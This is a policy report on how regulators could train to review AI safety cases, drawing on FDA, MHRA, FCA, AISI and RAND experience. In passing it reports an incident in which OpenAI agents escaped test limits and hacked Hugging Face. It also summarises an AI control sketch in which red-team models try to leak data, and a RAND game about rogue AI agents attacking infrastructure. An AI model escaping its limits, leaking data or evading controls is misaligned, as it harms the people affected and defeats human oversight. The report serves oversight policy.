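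Officials noticed that some companies could prove only that they followed their own procedures. Others could also show that they monitored the results, and the most mature could point to a specific occasion when a measurement had led them to change a product. Reviewers of AI could use the same scale. Any developer can say that it runs evaluations before a release, but one that delayed a release because of an evaluation's results should have emails, meeting notes and a revised schedule to prove it.

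The FDA started without fixed criteria because it did not want to constrain the design of the appraisals too early, so the first appraisals produced findings too vague to support a regulatory decision. Staff then collected 250 performance indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security. The final report says that the FDA would have to define what it was looking for in advance if it ever used appraisals routinely. Exploring first was reasonable, but a government with only a few volunteers should decide at the start how many to use for exploration. For example, it could explore with the first three developers, then write down its criteria and try them on the rest.

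### Comparing the short review with the ordinary one

The FDA planned to test its method on both old and new products. For the old ones, staff took submissions the agency had already reviewed and cut them down to what a Streamlined Review would contain. They added a mock appraisal summary based on company visits and public comments. Reviewers with software experience then read the package and said whether they could make a decision from it. In 2019 the FDA reported that they generally could, and that the test had achieved its objectives.

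This result was weaker than it sounded, because a reviewer who feels able to decide may still decide wrongly. The mock summary also did not describe a real company, so the test could not show whether trust in a company's record would mislead reviewers. In 2020, after comparing the two kinds of review in stages, the FDA was less positive. It found that the software information that reviewers needed to reach a comparable outcome varied, and it was still looking for the reasons. Better instructions might help if the variation came from the products, but if it came from the reviewers, they were disagreeing much as Greenwell and colleagues' two readers did.

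The final report also found that product reviewers could use either a bare statement that the company had passed its appraisal or a detailed report that they could study. Summaries of intermediate length raised more questions than they answered, particularly for reviewers who had no first-hand experience of the appraisals. Similarly, a two-page summary of a developer's security review is unlikely to be much use to colleagues who later review the developer's models.

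For its next round of tests, the FDA intended to use more old submissions, this time ones it had authorised. A larger sample would have helped, but authorised products alone cannot show whether a shorter review catches bad ones, because a reviewer who approved everything would agree with the ordinary process every time. A fairer test would mix in products the FDA had turned down and hide the original decisions. Even with no disagreements, the test would need 59 products to show with 95% confidence that the two methods disagree on no more than 5% of products.

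### Too few products and too little legal power

For new products, the FDA planned to carry out both the new and the ordinary review, but to base its decisions only on the ordinary one. It soon ran short of products because it had limited formal use of the new method to the De Novo process, a route to market for new types of device with no equivalent already on sale, and the nine participating companies produced few such devices.

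When the FDA accepts a device through De Novo, it sets conditions called special controls, which also apply to later devices that claim to be equivalent, whoever makes them. Conditions written for the pilot would therefore have applied to companies that had never joined it. The FDA found that it could not limit the legal effects to volunteers or try the method on a broad sample of products.

While the pilot was running, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith had challenged its use of De Novo as a legal basis (Health Data Management's *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program*). The FDA's conclusion largely supports their objection. No unsafe product reached the market through this legal weakness, because every product still went through ordinary review. But the agency spent five years on a method it had no power to adopt, and an earlier legal opinion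 from outside the agency might have changed the design.

The FDA also could not require participants to provide anything beyond what was already required by law. Participants volunteered a lot of extra information, but in such different forms that staff struggled to develop a consistent method from it. The FDA's proposed solution to all these problems was for Congress to give it new powers. Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the agency, likewise argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that precertification deserves a second look and more support from Congress.

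New powers would solve only part of the problem. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough. Even if a law required companies to hand over their records, a good general record would not show that a particular product works. Appraisals can also become outdated as companies change. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in January 2021, in the middle of the pilot, and a 2018 appraisal of Fitbit would have provided little evidence about the new owner's decisions.

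FDA staff learned from the pilot how modern software companies test and update their products, and which parts of the FDA's own method failed. These lessons are about designing a review system. The FDA did not report whether the people involved became better at telling a safe product from an unsafe one.

### Learning to read safety cases for infusion pumps

The FDA had begun a different experiment in 2010, with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids into a patient's bloodstream. Many pumps had faults in their software, alarms or batteries. In April, the agency issued draft guidance that asked manufacturers to submit a safety case, which it called an assurance case, with each new pump. Manufacturers already needed the FDA's clearance to sell a pump, so its reviewers were making real decisions and could expect to see the work of weak companies as well as strong ones.

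*Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (2009), by Charles Weinstock and John Goodenough of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, presents part of a safety case for an imaginary pump. One of its examples would make a good first exercise for reviewers. The pump has to sound an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before its battery runs out, and the manufacturer submits tests in which it always does so. The reviewer should ask whether the tests included old batteries and different electrical loads. Even if the pump meets the requirement, the requirement may be wrong, because ten minutes may be too short for a nurse on a busy ward, or the nurse may be too far away to hear the alarm. Likewise, if an AI developer promises to detect misuse within an hour, a reviewer should ask how much harm someone could do in that hour.

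Weinstock and Goodenough proposed that reviewers first check the form of a safety case. Every part should connect to the top claim, and every branch should end in evidence or in a safety case that someone has already reviewed. Reviewers would then judge the reasoning, with Greenwell and colleagues' list of fallacies as further reading. Weinstock and Goodenough expected safety cases to make review quicker and more accurate. They also said that an argument's validity should not depend on the reviewer's experience, which is a good aim but hard to achieve.

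By August 2010, an FDA official was saying that manufacturers' first attempts at assurance cases had not been particularly successful, according to Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). In a talk the following year, *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (2011), Weinstock said that the FDA was finding too few "stepping stones" between the evidence and the claims. Manufacturers presented test results and a conclusion but left the reviewer to work out how the results supported the conclusion. Critics have found the same gap in the cyber template for frontier AI.

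The FDA treated 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012 as a pilot. *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that the FDA cleared more pumps, while manufacturers withdrew fewer submissions and took longer to answer the agency's questions. The FDA's own review time did not change significantly. This is encouraging, since reviewers were handling an unfamiliar kind of document alongside their ordinary work. It also does not support the hope that safety cases would make review faster, although a sample of 30 could easily hide a modest change.

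The rise in clearances is harder to interpret. Manufacturers may have found and fixed hazards while writing their safety cases, or reviewers may have been more easily persuaded by well-organised documents. The FDA was also urging manufacturers to meet it early in development, and in November 2011 it began inspecting all 20 registered manufacturers. Either measure could have improved the submissions. To find out whether the reviews had become more accurate, the FDA would have had to compare the safety record of the cleared pumps with that of earlier pumps.

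The FDA does not appear to have tested how consistent the reviews were, for example by giving the same pump to two reviewers who could not confer. The nearest evidence on usefulness comes from *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, for which Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners, including two assessors at an unnamed American federal agency. One assessor said that safety cases helped officials to be "less ambiguous and more focused" when they told a manufacturer what was wrong. Both found safety cases easier to review when manufacturers had written them with specialised software. As a group, the interviewees rated the difficulty of navigating a large safety case as the worst problem. Cheng and colleagues had invited 45 people, some of them personal contacts, and those who accepted may have liked safety cases more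 than those who did not.

The FDA also trained new device reviewers through a certification programme that lasted up to 18 months, according to Infection Control Today's *FDA Training Its Medical Device Reviewers*. The agency first tried it in April 2010, the month of the draft pump guidance, in a division that covered general hospital devices such as pumps. The programme covered device review in general, and its effect on how people read safety cases is unknown. But 18 months is a more realistic period for learning a profession than the short courses that did little for the BMJ's peer reviewers.

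By 2014 the FDA said it had no plans to hire extra reviewers for safety cases. Manufacturers did most of the work, and they disputed the agency's estimate of how long it took. The FDA estimated 112 hours per pump in *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a document for the White House budget office. One commenter said an experienced manufacturer needed about 560 hours. Another had surveyed manufacturers and found an average of nearly 13 months of one person's time, or roughly 2,000 hours. The FDA replied that much of this was safety work the law already required. The gap between these estimates may explain why Richard Chapman, who ran the FDA branch that reviewed pumps, said preparing safety cases was slowing submissions (The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*).

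The final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), came out in December of that year. In a talk to software specialists, *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (2015), Chapman quoted its instruction that an argument should explain why the evidence is adequate and how much confidence it deserves. This instruction directly addresses the missing stepping stones, so the FDA's experience with early submissions probably shaped what it later asked for. The process took more than four years, though, and frontier AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

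### The AI Airlock

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator helps companies test new products under supervision and uses the results to see how well its rules fit. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened one for medical AI, the AI Airlock, in 2024. The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) reports that the agency accepted four of 36 applicants for the pilot phase and seven of 51 for the second.

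The products in the pilot included a tool from Philips that helps write radiology reports and a system from Newton's Tree that monitors other AI tools in hospitals. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered uses such as clinical note-taking (MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026)). Its participants included Tortus, Numan, Panakeia and Octopath (MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025)).

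The companies did most of the practical work. They had to pay for their own studies and obtain their own data (MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*). In the second phase, officials helped choose the questions and advised on how to test them, but the companies carried out every test and analysed the results (MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*). The MHRA then combined the findings into its own report, which is not formal guidance.

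A company that tests its own product learns how it behaves, and officials who help plan the test and read the result learn where their rules are unclear. The Airlock found, for example, that products based on large language models can drift beyond their intended purpose if nothing restrains them. British law regulates a medical device according to the purpose its manufacturer states, so a note-taking tool that begins to suggest diagnoses may need much closer scrutiny than its maker planned for. Officials can use this finding to improve the rules, but it is not evidence that they could spot the problem in a company's documents without help. To practise that, they would have had to predict the results from the documents before the company ran its tests.

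The Airlock has done more than Pre-Cert to pass on its lessons. Its partners include the health department and Team AB, which represents the private bodies that certify most higher-risk devices in Britain, so some everyday reviewers were involved from the start. The MHRA also gave the Airlock's findings to a national commission advising it on new rules for AI in healthcare. Unlike most pilots, the programme was independently evaluated, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* covers the results.

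### The Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial companies in Britain, opened its sandbox in 2016, and many other countries have copied it. Companies use it to test a new service on a limited number of real customers, with safeguards they agree with the FCA. In the first two rounds, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 companies ran tests.

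In its 2017 report on the sandbox's first year, the FCA said that about 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in a 2020 study for the Bank for International Settlements that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than comparable companies that had not entered. These results are good for the companies and perhaps for competition, which the FCA has a legal duty to promote, but they do not show that the FCA became better at judging financial products.

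There is some evidence that the regulator learned from the sandbox. Several companies in it had trouble opening bank accounts, and the FCA noticed that banks seemed to be refusing whole categories of business instead of looking at each applicant. No single company could have seen this pattern. The FCA also tried out safeguards, such as having qualified advisers check the output of automated financial advice. Officials learned about the market and about running tests, but finding out whether they had also learned to recognise bad automated advice would require giving them good and bad examples and counting their mistakes.

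### Whether volunteers teach the right lessons

Voluntary pilots are useful because they let officials make mistakes with little harm. The FDA learned that its appraisals were too vague before any patient depended on them. If Congress had required precertification in 2017, the agency would have discovered this problem when companies were already selling products on the basis of their precertification.

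Volunteers are unrepresentative, however, and regulators then choose among them. The FDA accepted fewer than one in ten of its applicants, and the Airlock accepted about one in eight. Suppose a fifth of all AI developers would submit a seriously flawed safety case, but only one in 20 of those who volunteer would. Officials who reviewed one safety case from each of nine volunteers would have a 37% chance of seeing a seriously flawed one, compared with 87% if the nine developers were chosen at random. Officials in the voluntary pilot would probably finish it believing that safety cases are usually sound, and they would have had little practice at rejecting one.

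Choosing participants by lottery from the applicants would prevent the regulator from favouring impressive companies and would create a comparison group of similar companies that were not chosen. A lottery would not account for companies that never apply, and there may be too few frontier AI developers to hold one. The regulator could instead choose which document each volunteer submits, since a developer might otherwise offer its best safety case when an earlier one was weaker. Officials can also add flawed examples of their own. The infusion pump programme avoided much of the selection problem by adding a new kind of document to a mandatory review, but officials who depend on voluntary access to frontier models have no such review.

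Small pilots make it hard for officials to tell which problems are common, because seven products in seven areas of medicine can reveal seven different problems. Officials can learn more from a few participants by having several reviewers assess each submission separately. If five reviewers each assessed nine submissions, officials would have 45 reviews to compare. They could learn a lot about how much reviewers differ, though still not much about developers.

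Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee, is a danger in any programme that relies on goodwill. The FDA described its appraisals as collaborative and confidential, and its staff helped companies prepare for them. In the Airlock, companies wrote the case studies about their own products. A regulator may also avoid awkward questions because it wants a pilot to succeed, especially if ministers have already praised the pilot. Participation can also help companies attract investment, as the FCA's sandbox suggests, which gives them a reason to join that has nothing to do with safety.

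Pre-Cert's record is some evidence against the fear of capture. After five years of working closely with Apple, Roche and the other companies, the FDA said that an appraisal could not replace product review for all moderate-risk devices. It could reach this conclusion without taking anything away from the participants because it had kept ordinary review for every product. *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, the FDA's page of answers to common questions, also said that the agency did not intend to give companies in the tests a stamp of precertification. A government that reviews AI safety cases for practice could likewise keep its ordinary review and give no stamp, and it could forbid developers to mention the practice review in their advertising. It could also have someone outside the team write the evaluation, as the MHRA did.

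Lessons can easily stay with the small team that ran a pilot. The FDA proposed dedicated, specially trained appraisal teams with standard outputs to make the results consistent. This might improve the appraisals but widen the gap between the appraisers and everyone else, and the reviewers without first-hand experience had the most trouble with the summaries. With infusion pumps, the agency's regular reviewers read the safety cases from the start, so the experience stayed in the department that needed it.

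An AI review body could assign at least one permanent reviewer to every practice review, choosing a different person each time. To measure how well the lessons spread, the team could write up what it learned after each practice review and give the write-up to half of the colleagues who had not taken part. Both halves would then review a similar safety case with known flaws. If those who had read the write-up found no more flaws than the others, the team would need to teach its colleagues another way, perhaps by having them sit in on the next review.

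## Voluntary government review of frontier models in Britain and the United States

Officials who examine frontier models in Britain and the United States have no equivalent of the ordinary review that the FDA could rely on during its pilots. Developers choose whether to show officials a model before release, and whether to share their argument that the model is safe.

### From testing models to sketching arguments

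Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) started in November 2023 as a testing organisation. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which looks back on the institute's first year, reports that AISI had tested four large language models from major companies, examined several models before release and begun joint testing with its American counterpart. AISI thought that independent tests could check companies' safety claims, but that the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

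AISI's tests came in three tiers. A light, automated round took one to two weeks, including the report. If that round turned up something worrying or surprising, AISI spent another week or two on a standard round, in which people wrote better prompts and devised new attacks. An elevated round, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes a trial with volunteers, could take several weeks.

The tiers save time, but their errors compound. If each of the first two rounds catches 80% of the models that deserve a closer look, and the misses are independent, only 64% of those models reach the elevated round. AISI called it an open question how far a quick test can replace a slow one. An official who hears that AISI found nothing alarming should therefore ask which round the testing reached.

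Some of this work is close to reviewing an argument. AISI maps the steps by which an ability, such as writing code, could lead to real harm, and it said that it could not turn test results into risk assessments without this. It works with specialists to check that a harmless stand-in task resembles the dangerous one. It also found that a model's performance varied greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score in one kind was weak evidence about the others. Someone who learned these lessons on AISI's own tests should be quick to spot the same weaknesses in a developer's tests. But AISI's testers know which tasks they tried and dropped, whereas a reviewer who receives a finished document has to ask the developer.

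From 2024 AISI also helped to write safety cases, starting with the cyber template. Its later sketches covered arguments developers will need once models are too capable for inability arguments. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues at AISI and the research group Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent will not leak secret data. A red team builds models that try to leak data in a copy of the workplace, and the company measures how often its controls fail. Another AISI sketch, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), covers a model trained to be honest by debating another AI system.

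Writing a sketch teaches people where such arguments are weak, but it doesn't test whether they can find the weak points in a document that a company wrote to persuade them. AISI does not appear to have published a full review of a real developer's safety case, or the results of the red-team attacks on sketches that it planned in 2024. It may do such reviews in private. Its public work on best practice concerns measurement, and the document it completed with partner institutes in 2026 covers how to run tests well.

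AISI's methods show fairly well what kinds of staff it needs. Engineers build software that turns a model into an agent. Specialists in biology, chemistry and hacking write marking schemes and probe the model themselves, and other staff design trials that compare volunteers using AI with volunteers using a search engine. None of this work requires experience of assessing a reactor or an aircraft, and it is unclear how many of AISI's hundred or so technical experts spend their time on safety arguments. Three kinds of experience helped the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, and AISI clearly has plenty of two of them, AI and evaluations.

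### Seventeen days without access

AISI's access to models has always depended on the attitudes of companies and governments. In 2024 a Commons committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. By May 2026 access looked secure. In a debate that month, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister praised AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos.

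On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a senior official defended it as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

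The official's statement is hard to reconcile with the minister's praise in May, unless American reviewers had always gone first and had finished in time. Nobody outside the two governments and the companies could check this, because no public rule set out the policy.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI regained access after 17 days. In the meantime, it could presumably have used the new models as a paying customer, but with the safeguards on. AISI switches safeguards off to find out what a model can do. With them on, it could test how well a model refuses, but it would learn much less about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

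The 17-day interruption covered three models from two of the most important developers, and it was long enough for AISI to complete a light or standard round of testing. If American officials use all of a 30-day window and the developer releases the model the next morning, a British team waiting for them to finish gets no time before release. If the Americans finish in 17 days, the British team gets 13 days, which is enough for a light round and perhaps the start of a standard one.

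A legal right of access would not have settled this dispute by itself, because the companies are American and Britain cannot easily order them to hand over an unreleased model. Britain could make early access a condition of selling the model there, but a company might then face conflicting demands from two governments and choose the larger market. A treaty or a standing agreement between AISI and its American counterpart might help more.

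Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer assume it will have privileged access and should do more work that does not depend on it. They suggest that AISI help private British firms become trusted evaluators, which the UK Accreditation Service could then certify. This would take AISI beyond its current remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

Certification could work well for firms that run tests, because an accreditor can check whether a firm keeps logs and calibrates its methods. Certifying people to review arguments would be harder, because the accreditor would need a way to tell good reviewers from bad ones, and nobody has yet validated one for frontier AI.

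A team that practises only on live submissions has nothing to train on when access is interrupted. Reviewers can keep training if they also use the cyber template, DeepMind's argument and both versions of Anthropic's reports, which will still be available.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence on the subject on 13 October. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and senior officials. This order was good because each company had to answer specific criticisms from people who knew the work. A review team could copy it by interviewing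 critics before the writers of the safety case.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in how Britain manages AI risks. Several concern the review of safety arguments directly:

- Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- The government has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
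- Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
- The government cannot restrict or halt a deployment.

The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The last of these is the most important for reviewers, because a company can release a model even if AISI's staff find a fatal flaw in its safety case.

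Better training would help with only one of the five gaps listed above, the lack of independent verification, and even a skilled reviewer needs something to verify. Closing the other four gaps is up to Parliament and ministers. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

It also proposes several kinds of law that would work together, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty would give AI reviewers something like the legal test that nuclear inspectors already have.

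In its summary, the committee asks for "safety-proof evidence" before release. Taken literally, this would stop every frontier release, because no developer can prove that a model is safe. Under a loose reading, test scores alone might be enough. Parliament would have to specify the standard of evidence it wanted, and reviewers who had already practised on real safety arguments could tell it which standards were achievable.

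British law would also apply to only some of the models that people in Britain use. The committee notes that US and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers increasingly release models that anyone can download. AISI can test a downloaded model as thoroughly as it likes, but it may have no safety argument from the developer to review.

### Whether AISI should become a regulator

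The committee describes AISI as "not a regulator", and people disagree about whether it should become one. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body that does not regulate. It would develop the science of evaluation, promote international standards and support outside assessments of whether developers' safety practices are adequate. The campaign group ControlAI instead proposes turning AISI into a statutory regulator that licenses frontier developers and enforces safety standards.

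The argument for keeping AISI out of regulation is that engineers speak more freely to people who can't punish their employer, as Anthropic's frankness with METR suggests. But Britain has few people who understand frontier models, and a second organisation would have to hire from the same small group, which is an argument for giving AISI regulatory powers.

A separate regulator with AISI as its technical adviser seems a sensible compromise, but its officials would have to rely on AISI's reports of tests they had not seen. The FDA's precertification pilot showed how hard such second-hand summaries can be to use. Britain could reduce this problem by having future regulatory staff work inside AISI for a year before the new body opens.

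### The government's position and AISI's letter

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill to do so by October 2026, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used this power.

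On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government about an incident in July in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and how confident the government was that developers' tests before release were robust enough. To answer the second question properly, officials would have to do a reviewer's work of reading and judging the developers' evidence.

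Later that month, Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs a clearer statement of principle on 30 November (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He wants humans to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers to disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly, and AI to serve good ends. He also wants independent experts, possibly embedded in the companies, to check whether developers are managing the risks effectively. Britain will take these principles into its G20 presidency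 in 2027.

Independent checking is now government policy in principle, but Burnham did not say who the experts would be, what documents they would see or what would happen if they were dissatisfied. Byrne objected that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the principles came from conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had called for intervention. That is encouraging, but a company can sincerely want rules for the industry and still redact a report about itself.

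Burnham was responding partly to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter from AISI's directors that had arrived the day before. The directors said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

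The letter is probably the best evidence that voluntary cooperation has given the government useful expertise. Three years of testing enabled AISI to warn the prime minister, who publicly changed the government's stance the next day. But the letter is a judgement about the whole field, so officials cannot use it to decide whether a particular company's argument about a particular model is sound.

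Reviewing looks harder if nobody can show that today's safety methods will work on stronger models. A developer that relies on those methods then has to argue from weaker evidence, and reviewers have no established standard for how much weaker that evidence can be. They also have less time to develop one if AI is speeding up its own development.

### The American 30-day window

Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government invites developers to let it examine a new model for up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework for these reviews and would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents. The administration did not publish the framework.

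Outsiders know only part of how the reviews work. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the most visible reviewer and has agreements with several developers to evaluate their models. It is probably not the only reviewer, since the request to hold models back from AISI came from the White House and referred to testing by US authorities in general.

What developers hand over is even less clear. In the order, the administration asks them for previews of models, and CAISI's published agreements concern evaluations and research. The administration's public statements don't show that officials also receive a written argument that the model is safe, or that they would review one. A developer could include one voluntarily, and Anthropic already writes risk reports that it could send.

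If officials wanted to review arguments, 30 days would leave them little time. The table compares that period with how long AISI's tests and earlier reviews of arguments have taken.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| AISI's light tests, including the report | 1–2 weeks |
| AISI's standard tests | 1–2 weeks |
| AISI's elevated tests | several weeks |
| METR's first draft on the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 2 weeks |
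| METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research | 52 days |
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report | 67 days |
| Outside review of DeepMind's safety case, part-time | 3 months |

Only one of the argument reviews would have fitted in the time available, and in that one METR was returning to an argument it already knew well. Testing may not fit either, especially for the models that worry testers most. Testing a model that needed all three of AISI's rounds, one after another, would take at least five weeks if "several weeks" means three or more.

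More staff would help. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so four full-time reviewers could match the roughly 78 working days that the outside team spent on DeepMind's safety case. But releases come in clusters. OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day in September, and two such reviews would have needed eight people. If each reviewer costs $250,000 a year, eight would cost $2 million, a fifth of CAISSI's reported budget, excluding any spending on testing.

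Reviewers also lose time waiting for answers, especially when an answer raises new questions, as some of Anthropic's did for METR. Extra staff cannot recover that time. Developers tend to test the finished model before writing up the argument, so reviewers might not receive it until the third week of the window.

Officials could avoid most of this by reading, before the 30 days begin, the parts of an argument that change little between models. They could then spend the 30 days on new test results and whatever has changed. A developer would have to agree to send drafts of its argument, and the government would need to publish a description of what it wanted to see.

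The government currently cannot approve or block a launch under the framework. Three proposals in Congress, none of them yet law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Skill without authority

Supporters of the voluntary approach want governments to learn before they regulate. In evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament, a government witness argued for building up public sector expertise first, notably through AISI, and then regulating quickly where things go wrong. AISI's record supports the case for building expertise first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, attracting leading technical staff despite paying less than companies do, and writing testing software that institutes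 in other countries now use. A law passed in 2023 would have given regulatory powers to a body with almost no one able to use them.

The second half is weaker. Regulating only after things have gone wrong is a poor plan for a catastrophe, though it is reasonable for small, frequent harms that officials can learn from. Britain also had a warning in the July incident at Hugging Face, but ministers were still discussing principles four months later.

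Critics reply that voluntary review trains people whose judgements nobody can enforce or contest. The lack of challenge may harm training more than the lack of enforcement, though enforcement gets more attention. A regulator that refuses a licence usually has to give reasons, and the company's engineers and lawyers will look for mistakes in them. An adviser who sends a private opinion may never hear why the company ignored it. If AISI's staff objected to three safety cases in a year and the developers released all three models without incident, the staff might have been wrong, or right about risks that happened not to materialise. A written reply from each developer would teach them more than the absence of incidents.

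Private opinions are also unfair to developers in one respect. If word spread that AISI had doubts about a model, customers might avoid it, and the company would have no formal way to appeal.

Trust between officials and companies makes early access possible, but it can make them too close. In the September letter, Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, was taking a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair, calling it "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA does not review models, but the same few people move between companies, advisory posts and public bodies, and a review team will need rules about this before it gets powers it could misuse.

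The evidence so far suggests that voluntary cooperation is a good way to train testers. It shows very little about whether the same arrangement trains people to judge arguments, because neither government has published an example of its officials doing so. Both could find out with little effort by asking each developer to send its written safety argument with the model and to reply in writing to the reviewers' main objections. After each release, they could publish a one-page record of what the developer provided or refused to provide, how long the reviewers had, how far the testing went and which objections remained unresolved.

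## Tabletop exercises on decisions to release a model

Officials who rarely receive a real safety argument can practise on an invented one. In a tabletop exercise, people take assigned roles, such as minister or company executive, and talk through a fictional situation. A facilitator gives them new information as events unfold. In a debrief, the players review what they decided and why.

Tabletop exercises reveal little about whether equipment works, but they are cheap and let people practise difficult judgements. A player who wants a dangerous model taken offline can announce that it is offline and move on. In a live drill, somebody would have to find the engineer with the right permissions and check that the model had stopped. Tabletop exercises also give quicker feedback than reviewing a real document. The outside team spent three months on DeepMind's safety case, and nobody can yet say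 which of the team's criticisms were right. The writer of a fictional safety case knows where its flaws are and can tell the players the same afternoon.

### Games about AI crises

The American research organisation RAND runs the largest known programme. Its "Day After" games concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task. Girven, who works on the games, reported in October 2025 that RAND had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs.

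*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin has hit vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The facilitator then asks them to reassess their first decisions.

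The players' advice depended on who or what they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if an AI agent had gone rogue, they wanted China's help to contain it, and they could not do both. They concluded that the government needed tougher infrastructure, a plan made in advance, and the ability to trace such attacks and analyse AI models quickly. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and one of the four groups had only one among its 12 players.

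Another RAND game is closer to a reviewer's work. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it, in which an American company says it has built AGI and asks for government support, while China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. Players had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to have people who could do this. They disagreed about how urgently to act, partly because they had different ideas of what "AGI" meant. A review team would have avoided some of this disagreement by first asking the company to define its claim.

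*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest set of runs, ten exercises with a total of 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The participants debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases.

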